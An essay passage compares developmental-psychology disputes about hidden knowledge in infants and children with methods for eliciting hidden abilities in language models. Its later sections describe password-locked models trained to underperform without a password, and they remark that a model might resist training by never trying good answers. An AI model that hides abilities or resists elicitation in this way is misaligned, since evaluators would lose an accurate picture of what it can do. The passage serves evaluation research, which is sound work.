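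The psychologist Robert Siegler found something similar in an older experiment that did not rely on speech. He asked children which side of a balance scale would go down. Many five- and eight-year-olds used the same rule, that the side with more weight always drops, and ignored how far the weights were from the centre. Of these children, the eight-year-olds were more likely to adopt a better rule after instruction. Their head movements beforehand had suggested that they were taking in the distances, and a further test confirmed that they were and that the five-year-olds were not. This difference helped to explain which children would learn, even though they had all given the same answers.

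### Making the task easier

Piaget also tested conservation of number. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes the usual method. An adult lays out two matching rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult spreads out one row and asks again. Younger children then say the longer row has more.

A child might give this answer without believing it. When an adult deliberately changes something and then repeats a question, the child may think the adult wants a different answer. In *Conservation Accidents* (1974), McGarrigle and Donaldson removed this cue by having a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row, apparently by accident. Most of the four- to six-year-olds then said that the rows still had the same number of counters. Only a small minority said so when the adult moved the counters on purpose.

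The change may have distracted children as well as removing a misleading hint. A child watching the teddy's mischief may have paid little attention to the counters and simply repeated the earlier answer, "the same". That answer was correct, but the child might have given it even if the teddy had secretly taken a counter away. A good test therefore needs some trials on which the number really changes.

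Gelman ran experiments that meet this requirement, with children aged two and a half to five. She showed them a small set of objects and secretly altered it, either by adding or removing an object or by changing only the length of the row or an object's colour. The children noticed both kinds of change. When the number had changed, they said so, and said that someone must have put an object in or taken one out. When it had not, they insisted that the number was the same. Children who were just repeating an earlier answer would have given the same answer in both cases.

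She claimed that these children had only a limited ability. They reasoned well about sets of two to five objects, but seemed to need to count a set before they could reason about it, whereas older children can compare large rows by pairing off the objects. She was also sceptical of other attempts to simplify Piaget's task. One well-known experiment had seemed to show that two-year-olds understand conservation, but in a later study, the experimenters who expected two-year-olds to do well came closest to repeating the result.

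Hu and Frank's chair-and-coat problem had a similar weakness. Anyone who simplifies a test has to check that a child or model without the ability would still fail it.

### Using teaching as a test

Psychologists have also tried teaching children who fail a task, to see how quickly they learn. In 1969 Gelman trained five-year-olds who had failed conservation tests. On each trial she showed them three items, such as rows of counters or sticks, asked them to pick two that had the same number or length, or two that differed, and told them when they were right. She varied the arrangement, so the children could succeed consistently only by ignoring misleading features such as the spacing of the counters. Afterwards they did very well on conservation of number and length, and many also passed tests with liquid and clay, which she had not taught.

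Children who pass a conservation test after training may have learned conservation from it, or they may have learned which part of the display the question was about, in which case they already understood conservation. In her 1978 review, Gelman argued that many training studies uncover an ability rather than build it. Her main evidence was how little training some children needed. In a study by Botvin and Murray, first-grade children who had failed conservation tests either joined a short discussion with children who had passed, or merely heard the group give its conflicting first answers. Both groups improved greatly, even on number and amount, though the questions they had heard were about weight and mass. Gelman asked how this could happen unless the children already knew something about the rules.

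The newly successful children were not simply copying, since they tended to give different reasons from the children they would have copied. Children who had passed from the start tended to explain that the change was reversible, or that a gain in one dimension made up for a loss in another, while the newly successful children more often said that nobody had added or taken anything away.

Gelman's argument depends on how much a child could learn from scratch in a few minutes, and nobody has an independent measure of that. A child might learn a simple rule such as "if nobody adds or removes anything, the amount is the same" after hearing it only once, and the rule would apply to number, weight and liquid. Success on new materials shows that the children learnt something general, but they could have learnt it during the lesson.

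Children can learn from being tested. *Task orders and stages of development in conservation training* describes an experiment in which children in a control group, who took the tests but received no training, improved substantially between two tests given two weeks apart. The proposed explanation is that the earlier test had served as training. Only children who already showed partial conservation improved this way, which suggests that they were building on knowledge they already had. Without a control group, a researcher would have credited such improvement to the training.

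Hornblum and Overton's study of elderly people is a clearer case of revealing an existing ability. Some participants failed conservation tests but improved very quickly with a little feedback. They had presumably understood conservation for most of their lives, so the feedback is unlikely to have taught it to them. These participants are the nearest human equivalent to a password-locked model. Researchers cannot be as sure that five-year-olds already had the ability.

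Gelman thought that a young child's understanding was real but simpler than an older child's. If so, a lesson could both reveal that understanding and teach the child more. Retraining gpt-oss similarly revealed some ability and taught some.

### Knowledge that comes in degrees

Every explanation so far has treated a hidden ability as something a child either has or lacks. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues questioned this in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997). In looking tests, infants seem sensitive to hidden objects at three and a half months, but they do not retrieve them until about eight months. The usual explanation is that younger infants already understand that objects still exist when hidden, but cannot yet combine the actions needed to search for them.

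Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds to retrieve a toy that was out of reach. The infants were more successful when they could see the toy than when a screen hid it. Both cases required the same actions, so difficulty in combining those actions cannot fully explain why infants fail to search for hidden objects.

Alternatively, infants might represent a hidden object weakly at first and more strongly with experience. Munakata and colleagues used a small neural network to show how this could work. Step by step, the network received a simplified scene in which a barrier moved in front of a ball and then moved away. At each step it had to predict what would be visible next. While the barrier covered the ball, the input contained no sign of the ball, so the network could predict the ball's return only by keeping a trace of it in its activations. Training strengthened the connections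 that maintained this trace. The researchers measured the network's sensitivity to the hidden ball by comparing its predictions with and without a ball behind the barrier.

They then added a second output to represent reaching. Early in training, the trace of the hidden ball was strong enough to affect the network's predictions but too weak to produce a reach. With further training, the trace became strong enough for both.

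Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of an infant's representation of a hidden object runs from 0 to 1. The infant looks longer at an impossible event when the strength is above 0.3, but reaches for the object only when it is above 0.7. At a strength of 0.5, the infant passes the looking test and fails the reaching test. A psychologist who asks only whether the infant knows that the object is there will get a different answer from each test. Neither result is a mistake, because the tests require different strengths of the same representation.

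This account also fits a result that falls between the two. Infants of five to seven months reach for an object in the dark some months before they reliably remove a cover to get one. The sight of the cover may compete with the memory of the object behind it, so infants would need a stronger memory to search there.

The simulation shows only that graded knowledge could produce the gap. Munakata and colleagues also set the network to learn reaching more slowly than prediction, which builds in part of the delay. Researchers can directly measure the strength of a representation in an artificial network, but not in an infant. In infants, psychologists infer it from the same tests that it is supposed to explain, so they could account for almost any order in which infants pass the tests by adjusting the thresholds afterwards.

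Graded knowledge, which varies in strength, would explain how a model could hold information it cannot yet act on. Park and colleagues' image generators may have gone through such a stage before they responded correctly to ordinary inputs. For an evaluator, a weak trace of dangerous knowledge would matter mainly if a better prompt or a little training could make it strong enough to use.

### Counterparts in the study of models

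The psychologists' methods correspond only loosely to those that researchers use on language models. The table below gives the nearest match for each one.

| Method with children | Nearest method with models | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of expectation | Reading word probabilities | A probability is a direct measure of what the model predicts, but only about text. Looking time is an indirect sign of an expectation about the world. |
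| Looking at a named picture | Comparing the probabilities of two answers | The infant really chooses where to look. A model may prefer one listed answer to another and still write something else. |
| Gesture that differs from speech | Probe | Children produce gestures themselves, and an observer can see what they mean. Researchers have to train a probe, which may learn to work out the answer on its own. |
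| Simpler task | Reading word probabilities instead of asking a question | A simpler task can still mislead a child about what the adult wants. Reading probabilities removes the question, but cannot test skills that take many steps. |
| Training study | Fine-tuning | A child gets a short lesson and cannot return to the earlier state. Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples, but researchers can keep an untouched copy for comparison. |

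Developmental psychologists have no close counterpart to activation steering. A psychologist can give a child a hint, but the child still has to hear and understand it. Nobody can directly strengthen a five-month-old's representation of a hidden box and then see whether the infant reaches for it.

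## Why do psychologists dispute what infants' looking shows?

When infants look longer at an impossible event, psychologists can explain it in two ways. On a rich interpretation, the infants are using knowledge or reasoning, such as an expectation that a hidden box will stop a screen. On a lean interpretation, they look longer because of simpler processes, such as a preference for new sights or for more movement.

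At a conference in Washington in April 1997, Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke debated what infants' looking shows. In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, Haith (1998) asked how much of the cognition was in the infant's head and how much in the theorist's, and complained that his colleagues were reading far too much into infants' behaviour.

Researchers first used looking time to find out whether infants could tell one pattern from another. An infant who has lost interest in one pattern and then looks longer at a second must have noticed a difference between them. Violation-of-expectation experiments use the same measure to support claims about what infants understand, which is a much bigger step. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, summarise Haith's objection that infants sometimes look longer at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar.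 A longer look at either event could therefore have a perceptual explanation, and an appeal to reasoning adds an unnecessary assumption. Haith wanted researchers to rule out every perceptual explanation before considering a cognitive one.

In *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, Spelke (1998) replied that no science could meet this standard, because any finding has endless alternative explanations. One of her examples was an experiment in which Karen Wynn showed infants an object, covered it with a screen and then added a second object behind the screen. The infants looked longer when the screen came away to reveal one object than when it revealed two. Haith suggested that a sensory trace of each object, something like an afterimage, might have lasted until the screen came away. Spelke answered that in adults such traces last at most a tenth as long as his explanation required,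 and that nobody had found longer ones in infants. The explanation also failed to cover experiments in which objects stayed hidden for much longer or moved while out of sight.

She also thought Haith had misapplied parsimony. A theory that credits infants with very little has to explain how they learn everything else, so the simplest description of an infant may not be part of the simplest theory of development. She proposed that both sides should produce evidence for the processes they appeal to. This standard seems fairer than Haith's rule, and sceptics were able to meet it.

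### A simpler account of the rotating screen

The infants in Baillargeon and colleagues' experiment looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing than at the possible 120-degree one, although they were already familiar with the longer swing. Novelty could not explain this, but Bogartz and colleagues argued that the infants could have looked longer because the swing was familiar. Infants who have not finished taking in an event may prefer to keep looking at it, and only later prefer something new.

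They wrote the competing explanations into one model:

looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

L is how long infants look in general. The model adds S if the screen moves differently from how it moved in the first phase, and subtracts S if it moves the same way. S is positive for infants who prefer a new screen movement and negative for those who prefer the familiar one. The model adds B if the box has appeared or disappeared since the first phase, and subtracts B if it hasn't. It adds P if the event is impossible and subtracts P if it is possible.

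For infants who began with the 180-degree swing and no box, the model predicts L − S + B + P for the impossible event and L + S + B − P for the possible one. The difference, 2P − 2S, is positive if the infants notice the impossibility, but also if they just prefer the familiar swing, so the original experiment could not separate these explanations. For infants who began with the possible event, the difference is 2P + 2S. Testing both groups lets researchers estimate P and S separately.

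Bogartz and two colleagues had introduced this approach in 1997 with a different experiment, in which toy rabbits passed behind a screen. For the rotating screen, they tested 36 infants aged about five and a half months. Twelve saw the plain 180-degree swing first, 12 saw the possible event first and 12 saw the impossible one first, and all of them then saw every event. S and B accounted for much of the variation in looking time, and adding P explained almost nothing more (p = 0.92). Infants who began with the impossible event also did not take longer to lose interest in it, as they might have if it had surprised them.

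A second experiment tested the familiarity explanation directly. The researchers showed 52 infants either three or seven trials of a plain swing before the test events. Among those who had seen the 180-degree swing, three trials led to longer looking at the impossible event, as in the original study. After seven trials, infants looked slightly longer at the possible event, although the impossible event was unchanged. The average S rose from −3.4 seconds to 0.6.

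Two other teams reached similar conclusions in the same year. Schilling found that four-month-olds preferred the familiar swing after seven trials and the new one after 12, which fits the idea that younger infants need longer to take in an event. Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, showed 48 infants computer animations and found that they responded to perceptual novelty, but found no sign that they responded to impossibility.

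The lean account has trouble explaining the original result, because those infants were five months old and had watched the plain swing for about seven trials on average. In Bogartz and colleagues' second experiment, seven trials were enough to end the preference for the familiar swing at about that age. Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues (2000), in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, pointed out that roughly 30% of the infants in two of Baillargeon's later experiments never met her criterion for having lost interest. A leftover familiarity preference is therefore plausible in those experiments, but this doesn't show that it produced the original result.

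They also found another possible explanation in the timing. In the impossible event, the screen took 12 seconds to swing over and back, and the infants could see the box for two of those seconds. In the possible event, the screen took eight seconds, and the box was again visible for two. The infants looked at the impossible event for about 25 seconds and the possible one for about 14, so they saw the box for about four seconds in each. They may have kept looking until they had seen enough of the box. The original control experiment could not rule this out, because in that experiment the box stood to one side and never disappeared.

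In 1999, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer proposed another explanation, that infants like more movement. They found that infants looked longer at a 180-degree swing than at a 112-degree one even with no box and no earlier trials. But only infants who saw the larger swing first showed this preference. Bogartz and colleagues, who found no sign of it in the first phase of their own experiment, suggested that movement matters most when infants have no earlier event to compare with.

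Stahl and Kibbe, in *Great expectations* (2022), object that critics invent a new perceptual explanation for each experiment and ignore the consistent pattern across many experiments with different objects and designs. The objection has some merit here, since the critics offered three conflicting explanations of one result. But each explanation relies on a factor that the original experiment did not control, so the rotating screen is now poor evidence that five-month-olds represent hidden objects. They may still represent them, and Bogartz and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet explained Wynn's results.

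### Separating surprise from novelty

If longer looking at impossible events is only a response to novelty or familiarity, whatever affects one kind of looking should affect the other. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this by combining 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. In each study they took two differences:

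effect of unexpectedness = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

effect of visual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last familiar event

The expected event always looked new in some way, for example because a ball rolled along a different platform, but it broke no rule that infants might know.

| | Unexpected event | Merely novel event |
|---|---|---|
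| Extra looking | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Standardised effect (95% interval) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Studies with an effect above zero | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
| What predicted a larger effect | Younger infants | Repeating the first event until interest fell, instead of a fixed number of times |

The standardised effect is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but different things predicted them. Infants who lost interest faster in the first phase later looked longer at a merely novel event, but how fast they lost interest did not predict their response to an unexpected one.

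This last result counts against a general version of the familiarity explanation. If infants preferred unexpected events because they had not finished taking in the first event, the slowest infants should have shown the largest effect. The result is weaker evidence against explanations that do not involve novelty, such as a preference for more movement. The meta-analysis does not cover the rotating-screen experiment, because the earliest published study it includes dates from 2005.

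The effect of unexpected events may be smaller than 0.29. Imprecise studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished, although a second test found no such bias. Correcting for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by another. Both figures are above zero, so the effect is probably real. But the studies averaged 25 infants each, and many could easily have missed an effect that small. Bogartz and colleagues' finding that impossibility made no difference has the same problem, because it came from groups of 12. Spelke had already remarked that their approach had yet to be shown to be sensitive.

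Other kinds of behaviour may distinguish surprise from novelty better than looking time does. Dunn and Bremner repeatedly showed 20 six-month-olds a hand placing a toy, either a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. For half of the infants, the hand then placed the other toy behind the screen, and that toy was revealed. For the rest, the hand placed the familiar toy there, but the other toy was revealed. Both groups looked longer at the stage than before, with no significant difference between them. But the infants who saw the impossible switch also looked at their parent more often, an average of 1.9 times, up from 0.4, while the other group showed no significant change.

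They conclude that looks to a parent are a specific sign of violated expectation. But the comparison was not quite equal, because infants in the second group had already seen the new toy in the hand, whereas the switched toy was completely new when the screen dropped. A sudden new object might make an infant look to a parent even if the infant had not expected the old one.

Stahl and Kibbe defend the method mainly by arguing that many such measures agree. In one study they cite, infants' brain activity in Wynn's task resembled the activity associated with detecting an error. One lean account of her result is that infants preferred a single object because they had just seen one. The brain activity counts against this account, because there is no obvious reason for a familiar sight to produce an error signal.

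The most persuasive evidence that infants have expectations about objects comes from what they do after a surprise. In 2015 Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events such as a toy car apparently passing through a wall. The infants learnt new facts about such an object more readily than about one that had behaved normally. During play, they tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through something solid and to drop one that had seemed to float. Novelty alone would not explain why they chose the action that tested the particular rule the object had broken. In a later study, infants lost their preference for the surprising object once they saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. This is good evidence that infants near their first birthday have expectations about solid objects, but it does not show that infants of four or five months do, and much of the dispute is about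 that age.

### Infants' preference for helpers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants as young as six months judge others by how they behave. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the dispute that followed to show AI researchers how to test a claim.

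The infants watched a puppet show in which a circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top from below. In another a square pushed it to the bottom from above. The experimenters then encouraged the infants to reach for the triangle or the square, and almost all chose the helper. Control experiments tested other explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and found no clear preference.

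In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top with the triangle's help but never bounced in the other scene, a difference those controls had not accounted for. The infants might have chosen the triangle because they liked the bouncing. Scarf's team made three versions of the show, in which the circle bounced at the top after help, at the bottom after hindrance, or in both places. The infants tended to choose whichever shape went with the bouncing, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both scenes.

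Hamlin replied in 2015 that small differences in Scarf's show might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to reach the top. In her new experiments, infants preferred the helper when the circle's eyes pointed up the hill. This was a reasonable defence, since an infant who does not recognise the goal cannot recognise the help, and at that point either side could have been right.

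ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant study together, then repeated the experiment using video instead of live puppets. Hamlin had already used the video version successfully, and she took part in the replication. In 2024 the consortium published results from 37 laboratories and more than 500 infants. About half of the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance.

The null result is consistent with Scarf's explanation that bouncing attracted the first infants, but doesn't confirm it. The original preference may instead have been due to chance in a small sample. Live puppets might also hold infants' attention better than a video. However, if nearly all infants preferred helpers, as the original results suggested, a study of this size should have detected that preference even with a less engaging show.

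### Early understanding of false belief

A child who understands false belief knows that people act on what they think is true, even when their belief is wrong. Children under about four usually fail spoken tests of this. If a girl puts a toy in one place and someone moves it while she is away, these children say she will look in the new place.

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-olds already had some understanding that people can hold false beliefs. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and in some versions the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. In those versions, they looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the box where she should have believed it was. Perner and Ruffman soon suggested a simpler explanation, that infants might have learnt that people look for things where they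 last saw them. An infant could apply this rule without any idea of what the woman believed.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) measured where two-year-olds looked before a woman acted. In their videos, a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes, then took it away while she had her back turned. When a signal showed that she was about to reach, most of the children looked first towards the box where she should have expected the ball. They could not have been looking towards the ball, because it was gone. But the rule that people look for things where they last saw them would also have led the children to look at that box.

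Later results are mixed. Stahl and Kibbe cite 12 papers that support false-belief understanding in infancy and six with null or opposite results. In some of the supporting studies, infants stepped in to correct someone about to act on a false belief. The count cannot settle the dispute, because researchers are less likely to publish failures. In one of the six papers, two laboratories directly repeated the 2007 experiment and did not reproduce its result, even though Southgate and Csibra took part.

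Defenders of the early findings reply that some replications changed the method in important ways, such as using animations about which infants may have no expectations. Such changes can hide an ability. This reply is less convincing when a replication repeated the original method, and if researchers look for flaws only in failed replications, no result could count against the claim. Stahl and Kibbe accept that some of the original effects may not be real, but argue that this would not discredit the whole method. Their argument seems right, because although false-belief understanding in infants remains unproven, the evidence on solid objects does not depend on the evidence on beliefs.

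### Toddlers who fail where infants succeed

In 1992 Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds an object falling to the floor of a small stage. They then added a solid shelf above the floor, put a screen in front and dropped the object again. The infants looked longer when removing the screen revealed the object on the floor than when it revealed the object on the shelf. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (2000), Hood, Carey and Prasada turned this into a search task, and two-year-olds failed to find the object.

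The psychologist Rachel Keen discussed this puzzle in a 2003 article. In an experiment by her group, a ball rolled down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall showed above the panel, so a child who understood the set-up could tell which door to open. Two-year-olds chose roughly at random, and children did not do well until about age three.

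Two-year-olds can open doors, so clumsiness cannot explain their failure in the search task. Keen pointed out that infants in the looking task see the outcome and only have to notice that something is odd, whereas children in the search task have to predict the outcome and use that prediction to choose an action. Hu and Frank found a similar gap in language models, which could rank the right answer above the listed alternatives but still fail to write it.

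A simpler explanation is that four-month-olds know less than the looking task suggested. Bremner and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 47 infants of that age as they watched a ball roll behind an occluder (an object that blocks the view) towards an obstruction. The infants did not look longer when the ball appeared on the far side, which it could not have reached. If infants do not reliably notice blocked paths even when they only have to look, the toddlers' failure is less puzzling.

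Spelke favoured a third explanation, proposed by Munakata and colleagues, for why younger infants fail to reach for hidden objects. It holds that they do represent the objects, but only weakly. Munakata tested this with an object that moved briefly behind an occluder before coming within reach of six-month-olds. The infants reached for it more often if the lights also went out as it passed behind the occluder. Although the infants could see even less in the dark, the darkness hid the occluder, which may have been drawing their attention away from the object.

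Someone who wants to predict what a child will do should therefore give more weight to the search task. Similarly, when the harm depends on a model carrying out a plan, evaluators should give more weight to tests that require the model to act than to tests of what it recognises. A model that can recognise the flaw in a failed cyberattack may be unable to plan one that works.

### Standards of evidence that came out of the dispute

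Researchers now try to design a control for each lean explanation they can think of. Kibbe and Leslie (2019), for example, found that six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face turned into a ball, or a ball into a face. They then repeated the experiment with the face upside down. The shapes and colours differed as much as before, but the infants did not look longer. If they had been responding only to the visual change, they should have looked longer both times, so in the first experiment they had probably noticed that something like a person had become an object.

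Mitchell finds such controls rare in AI research. Her older example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An expert commission judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans succeeded only when he could see the questioner's face clearly and the questioner knew the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

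Her own group looked for something comparable in three AI reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. Each puzzle required a model to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids, and the model had to state the rule as well as give an answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules they stated were either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. A model may not have used the rule it stated, so this is imperfect evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, but it is still a reason not to treat the score alone as a measure of abstract reasoning.

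Agreement between measures helps most when the measures have different weaknesses. The sudden appearance of a new object may make an infant both look longer and look to a parent, so these two measures share a weakness. A preference for familiar things, however, does not easily explain why an infant drops a toy that seemed to float. Better recording also helps. Eye trackers can now record where on a display an infant looks and for how long, and *How we know what babies know* criticises reducing such data to a total number of seconds.

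Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It matters in infant research because experimenters make many choices, such as when a trial ends and which fussy infants to leave out, and any of these could bias a small study towards the expected result. Kunin and colleagues preregistered their main comparison. ManyBabies went further with the helper study by getting a journal to agree in principle, before the project began, to publish it even if the result was null.

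Replication across many laboratories gives a more precise estimate and makes the result less likely to depend on one team's habits. It cannot correct a flaw in the design, because every laboratory would repeat it. If 37 laboratories had shown infants the original puppet show, with the bouncing, and nearly all the infants had chosen the helper, Scarf's explanation would have been just as plausible as before.

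## Does fine-tuning reveal a hidden ability or teach a new one?

Researchers can hide an ability in a language model to check whether a method finds it, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with their password-locked models.

### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

To lock a model, the researchers trained a capable model with about 7 billion parameters on problems paired with answers. If the prompt contained a password, the answer was good. If it didn't, the answer came from a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters. The locked model learnt to solve problems well with the password and to imitate the weaker model without it.

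The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers without using the password. If its score rose to the level it reached with the password, fine-tuning had recovered the hidden ability. They ran this test on five tasks.

| Task | What fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Often a single demonstration |
| Mathematics problems | Often a single demonstration |
| Explaining errors in code | Few demonstrations, but the score stayed below its level with the password |
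| Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | A few hundred demonstrations |
| Applying simple functions in sequence (a toy task) | Few demonstrations, though more for models locked from the start of training |

A demonstration here is one problem with a good answer. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the training must have released an ability the model already had. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is only a letter, which carries less information than a page of working and is easier to memorise.

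The effect also spread beyond the training examples. When the researchers locked a model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations from one subject improved its performance on the other, even when each had its own password. Similarly, the five-year-olds whom Gelman trained on number and length later passed tests with liquid and clay. But demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never learnt to underperform did little to improve its performance on the locked subjects.

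Prompting was much less effective. Showing the locked model correct examples in the prompt did not raise its score, and guesses at the password worked only when they were very close to it. *The Elicitation Game* describes a later test on models with more robust locks. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, while prompting and activation steering did not.

### When fine-tuning misses the ability

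Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many Llama 7B answers were used in training. This is a problem for an evaluator who suspects that a model is better than any available expert, because nobody can write demonstrations good enough to bring out its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

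Demonstrations can also be correct but hard for the model to imitate, which probably accounts for the shortfall in explaining code errors. Training on reference explanations left a large gap, but training on answers from the model that supplied the good examples for the lock closed almost all of it.

An evaluator without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, provided that the locked model sometimes answered correctly without the password. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never found a correct solution, so there was little to reward. A model that recognised what the training was for might also resist it, for example by never trying a good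 answer.

These locks may be easier to break than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model, perhaps because a lock added at the end of training is superficial. To test that explanation, Greenblatt and colleagues locked some small models from the start of training on the toy task and others only after they had learnt it. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

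In most tasks, the researchers had specially trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, and they could not rule out that this made it unusually easy to bring back. An ability that a model picked up from a few scattered documents might need many more demonstrations. The experiments show that a few examples can reveal an ability, but an evaluator who needs thousands of examples cannot conclude that the model lacked the ability before fine-tuning.

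### Making a rare answer common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose that training elicits an ability if the original model could have produced the behaviour within a realistic budget of attempts, and creates it otherwise. They reject the idea that only reinforcement learning creates abilities, which is suggested by AI researchers' frequent description of training on demonstrations as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Demonstrations from a stronger model can teach a weaker one things it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning may only make a model's existing answers more frequent.

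Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible result of training follows a simple rule. For two answers a and b,

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Here p is an answer's probability before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before training a model gives a correct solution with probability 0.001 and a particular wrong one with probability 0.5, and that the rewards are 1 and 0. After training with β at 1, the wrong answer is still about 184 times as likely as the correct one. With β at 0.1, the correct answer becomes about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. An evaluator who asked the model each question once would see its score jump from almost nothing to nearly perfect, although the model could already produce the correct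 solution about once in a thousand attempts before training.

The rule also explains why reinforcement learning failed on some locked models. If p(a) is practically zero, no realistic reward will make the answer common, and the model will need outside help, such as demonstrations or a search tool.

Before fine-tuning a model, an evaluator can therefore ask it each question many times. If the model sometimes answers correctly, a later gain probably comes from eliciting an ability it already had. A lack of correct answers is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught a new ability, because a model securely locked with a password might fail thousands of times without it and still have the ability. The result also depends on the number of attempts, as Li and Liu acknowledge, so a model that never answers correctly in a hundred attempts may do so in a million.

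### How small a change is enough

Besides counting demonstrations, researchers can count how many of a model's parameters they need to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues compared a model's scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the two scores, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

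A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. That is too little to contain a body of biological knowledge or the skill of programming, so most of what the improved model used must already have been in its other parameters. However, 400 bytes is enough for an instruction such as "answer with a single letter", so part of the recovered gap could come from learning how to respond.

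*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes another very small intervention, in which researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter model became much better at reasoning. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of similar examples. They had apparently learnt to imitate the style of the reasoning without being able to do it.

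The large model still improved substantially when the researchers trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters. This rules out the explanation that it improved more simply because it had more parameters to train, but a large model may also learn more from each example. The large model's greater improvement suggests that it already had part of the reasoning ability, though the 29 examples could still have taught it something.

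### Measuring what a model learns in bits

A model can learn more from some examples than from others, so the number of examples is a crude measure of learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the information that a model takes from its training examples and can use on new ones.

Their measure uses the model's loss on each example, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model guessing between four options gives the correct one a probability of 0.25, so its loss is 2 bits. If it gives the correct option a probability of 0.87, its loss is 0.2 bits.

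The researchers record the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. When training is over, they measure the average loss on new questions of the same kind. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L is the final average loss on the new questions. In other words, EDL adds up how much worse the model's predictions were during training than at the end.

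Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per question and finish at 0.2. Model A reaches 0.2 after the first of eight examples. Its losses add up to 2 + (7 × 0.2) = 3.4 bits, and subtracting 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. Model B improves steadily over 800 examples, with an average loss of 1.1 bits. Its losses add up to 880 bits, and subtracting 800 × 0.2 = 160 leaves an EDL of 720 bits.

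An evaluator who saw only the scores before and after training could not tell these models apart, but B learnt 400 times as much from its examples as A did. B probably had to acquire the ability, while A probably needed only to learn which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which someone might want the answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already give all three answers needs only one example to learn which is wanted.

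A low EDL is evidence of a hidden ability only if fine-tuning also greatly improves performance, because a model that learns nothing useful also has an EDL close to zero. For example, a model trained on random answers may memorise them, but that does not help it with new questions.

The change in EDL as researchers add examples also helps distinguish a revealed ability from a new one. Model A had nothing left to learn after its first example, so with 800 examples its total would still be 1.8 bits, and its EDL per example would fall from 0.225 to about 0.002 bits. For a model that has to learn something new, EDL per example may rise at first. If a task requires ten separate facts and each example teaches one at random, a model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. Until then, it will keep failing on new questions about the facts it has not seen.

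### Tests on models with known abilities

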